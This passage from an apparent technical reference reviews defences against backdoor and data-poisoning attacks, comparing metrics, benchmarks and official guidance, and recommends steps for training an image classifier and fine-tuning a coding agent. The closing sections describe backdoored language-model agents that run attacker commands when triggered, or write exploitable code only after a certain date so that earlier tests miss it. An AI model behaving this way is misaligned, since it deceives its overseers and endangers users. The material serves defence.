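If each triggered request has a 1% chance of success, the agent will carry out the attacker's command at least once in about 27% of sessions with 32 such requests. An agent that passed the test with no successes in 300 tries could still have a 1% success rate. This calculation assumes that tries are independent, but they often are not. In Hu and colleagues' agents, successes clustered on certain prompts, so it is better to measure repeated tries directly and report the results by prompt.

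Averages hide failures too. If a defence stops nine triggers completely and does nothing about the tenth, the average ASR is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth succeeds every time. Medians can hide even more. If eight of ten training runs end with an ASR of 1% and the other two with 95%, the mean is 19.8% but the median is 1%. The trainer should look at the worst trigger and the worst run as well as the average.

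Some papers combine the ASR and clean accuracy in one score. *BackdoorBench* uses a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in either quantity counts as no change. In the running example, the undefended model has an ASR of 98% and clean accuracy of 93.8%, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The filter that turns every input grey scores (0.98 − 0.838 + 1) / 2, or 0.57, so a useless classifier rates higher than an undefended one. ASR and clean accuracy should therefore stay separate.

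A third number worth reporting is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. With a defence in place, the model may stop labelling a triggered image of a frog as an aeroplane but label it as a lorry instead. *BackdoorBench* found that most defences that lowered the ASR also restored the correct label on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, but often failed to do so on two datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Dunnett and colleagues found that even the two methods that lowered the ASR most were poor at restoring correct labels.

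### How researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the defences act on a model after training and 33% during it. Defences that act before training and hybrids that combine several stages together make up less than 5%, so there is much less research on filtering and preparing data than on repairing models.

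The tests in these papers leave out much of what a trainer needs to know:

- More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion says that the 73% used "only" the two small sets, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three datasets.
- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The introduction says that this almost never happens, but the count is the better guide.
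- At AI conferences, about 65% reported the ASR and 48% clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were 80% and 39%.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021.

The review shows that papers proposing these defences often lack the evidence to tell whether the defences work. Abad and colleagues also ran their own tests of about 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network designs. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing. The table shows results for three of the defences on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks. NAD corrects a trained model using a copy fine-tuned on clean images, and Metasift tries to pick out clean training data. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy.

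| Poison rate | NAD | Spectral signatures | Metasift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 68.3% | – / 69.1% | – / 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 32.0% / 65.1% | 41.4% / 53.6% | 8.3% / 12.6% |
| 1% | 33.2% / 64.5% | 63.5% / 57.9% | 22.7% / 12.3% |
| 5% | 20.5% / 61.8% | 79.6% / 55.0% | 47.5% / 12.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% / 62.1% | 95.3% / 46.5% | 68.3% / 9.1% |

The spectral filter probably does poorly at high poison rates because CIFAR-100 has so many classes. Each class has only 500 training images, so a 20% poison rate puts 10,000 poisoned images under one label beside 500 real ones. The filter deletes the images furthest from the average for their label, and here those would be the real ones. In the ten-class running example, poisoned images are a small minority of the "aeroplane" class. A poison rate copied from a paper can therefore produce a much larger share of poisoned images in the target class when the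 dataset has more classes.

NAD's average ASR falls as the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 5%, but the averages don't include the same attacks at every rate. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100, because that is the size of a whole class, so it is missing from the averages at higher rates. It was also one of the hardest attacks to stop, so its absence may account for much of the fall.

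Metasift appears ineffective in this table but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. Results also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% with one convolutional network and about 51% with a vision transformer, a newer design.

Abad and colleagues also scored how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. Three defences scored close to zero, but this isn't evidence that they are reliable, because two of them destroyed the ImageNet model's clean accuracy and the third failed to run on ImageNet. All these results use the settings in each defence's published code. The team acknowledges that using these settings probably understates what some defences could do, though a trainer who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble choosing better ones.

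### Two broader comparisons

*BackdoorBench* tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four networks, at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. For several defences, including the spectral filter, the attack success rate rose with the poison rate. For defences that fine-tune the model on clean data, the success rate often peaked at an intermediate poison rate and then fell. The benchmark attributes this to how well the backdoored model already fitted the clean images. At a 5% poison rate, the model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and correcting the errors changed the network enough to disrupt the backdoor.

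Dataset size also mattered. A pruning method called ANP, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, did well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 ways of repairing a trained image classifier, in 122,236 experiments covering eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poison rates. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The baselines were plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning, both from 2018. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. None of the newer pruning methods had a better median performance than fine-pruning, and only two newer fine-tuning methods clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, with some loss of clean accuracy. Many methods had a low median attack success rate but a long tail of failures.

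Most methods worked better against triggers that change from image to image than against fixed ones, although fixed triggers are supposed to be easier to defend against. Results against the plain BadNets patch varied widely. A trainer who tests a defence only against the newest attacks could miss a weakness to fixed triggers.

The two comparisons disagree about how much the poison rate matters. It made little difference to most methods in Dunnett and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not go below 1% and covered only the repair of finished models. *BackdoorBench* included methods that have to find the poisoned examples first, and these depend more directly on how many there are. The software is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Dunnett and colleagues used a modified version of the same toolkit.

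These two comparisons include few of the steps this reference follows, and neither gives much evidence about safe resizing or CutMix. They are useful to a trainer mainly as a warning about how much a result can change when one condition is different.

### What official guidance recommends

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), cites research for each kind of backdoor defence it describes: cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting and repairing the model, and certified defences. It gives no success rates, but it does describe the defences' limits. Most were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and one study it cites found spectral signatures and activation clustering ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

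Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee. One kind splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Suppose a trainer splits 50,000 photographs into 250 parts of 200. Ten poisoned photographs can change at most ten models. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so a prediction with a lead of more than 20 is safe whatever the trigger looks like. But 500 poisoned photographs could reach all 250 models, which removes the guarantee. A model trained on only 200 photographs also will not be very accurate.

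NIST also says that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data. The CIFAR-100 results above are an exception, because the poison outnumbered the real images in its class. Of the backdoor defences NIST covers, the closest to preprocessing is a certified method that adds noise to both training and test inputs. NIST does not separately recommend resizing, augmentation or transformation at inference.

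The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is mostly about where data comes from and who has changed it. It recommends reliable sources, a signed log of every change, cryptographic hashes, and a check for malicious material before data enters the system. When a trainer permanently resizes, crops or flips an item, the new version should get its own documented entry. The guidance cites technical standards for signatures, encryption and storage. These measures stop someone from altering a dataset unnoticed, but not from supplying data that is already poisoned. The guidance also advises asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material, but this can't cover poison that nobody has found.

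NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack seen in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. The trainer could then use the log's record of sources to remove everything else from the same supplier.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists poisoned training data among the ways that attackers keep a foothold. PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, a third-party copy of an ATLAS entry, recommends detecting and removing poisoned data before training, and doing so repeatedly for models that keep learning. The entry's description includes no specific filter and no measure of how well one works. PromptRiskDB also reproduces "Input Restoration", the preprocessing of all incoming data to undo possible adversarial perturbations. Removing a trigger such as a visible sticker or an ordinary file path is a different problem, and the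 tests in earlier sections give little reason to expect general preprocessing to do it.

The guidance is sound on provenance, where laboratory papers offer little help. A trainer choosing a filter or transformation still has to rely on experiments, including their own.

### An image classifier trained on scraped photographs

If the 50,000 photographs in the running example come from the open web, and a mistake would be embarrassing but not dangerous, the following steps are a reasonable choice.

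1. Accept at most 50 photographs from any one website, use many websites for every class, and record each file's address and hash. An attacker then needs at least ten sites to place 500 images. This is the only step that limits the poison count without having to recognise the poison.

2. Shrink every photograph once with area scaling, and use the small copies from then on to guard against image-scaling attacks.

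3. Train a first model and run a filter such as FLARE on its internal representations, with a person checking the flagged groups. The published tests of FLARE began at a 2% poison rate, so the trainer should plant backdoors at 1% and below to find out where it stops working.

4. Train the final model with CutMix, which costs little or no accuracy and works well against visible patches.

Shrinking and padding at inference lowers accuracy by a few points, so the trainer can leave it out unless tests with the planted backdoors show that it stops triggers the other steps miss. MaxUp and strong differential privacy lower accuracy too much for this case.

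The largest remaining risk is optimised clean-label poison like *Sleeper Agent*'s. Reviewers cannot see it, and none of the studies above tested CutMix against it. An attacker with many websites can bypass the first step, and a meaningful object that occurs mostly in one class may pass all four steps. If wrongly predicting "aeroplane" could injure someone, the system needs a second check that does not depend on this classifier.

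### A language model fine-tuned as a coding agent

A company fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 example conversations from four suppliers, to build an agent that will read files and run commands. A backdoor would do more harm here and the input is harder to clean, so more of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do.

The company should first check the model file's signature, because cleaning the conversations can't remove a backdoor already in the weights. It should then remove supplier names, user names and distinctive templates from the conversations, compare word frequencies between suppliers to catch crude triggers, and have a person read whatever a language model flags as suspicious. Paraphrasing is worthwhile for prose from suppliers the company can't vouch for, but not for code or file paths.

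Correct examples with many different file paths, dates and company names may weaken triggers made of ordinary strings, and they are useful for training the agent anyway. After training the agent on the full mixture, the company should test it with planted triggers of each kind, running each prompt 32 times.

At inference, the company should skip ONION and back-translation because they could damage file names and instructions. It should instead rely on the limits that Hu and colleagues recommend: isolation, a list of allowed commands, and human approval of risky commands. These limits apply even if every earlier step has missed a backdoor.

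Blocking forbidden commands does not help when the harmful behaviour looks like the agent's normal work. A model that writes exploitable code after a certain date can do so without using one, and it will pass any test run before that date unless the tester changes the clock. A company using the agent should repeat its tests with future dates and put the agent's code through the same security review as code from an unknown contractor, although both reviewers and scanners can still miss subtle flaws.
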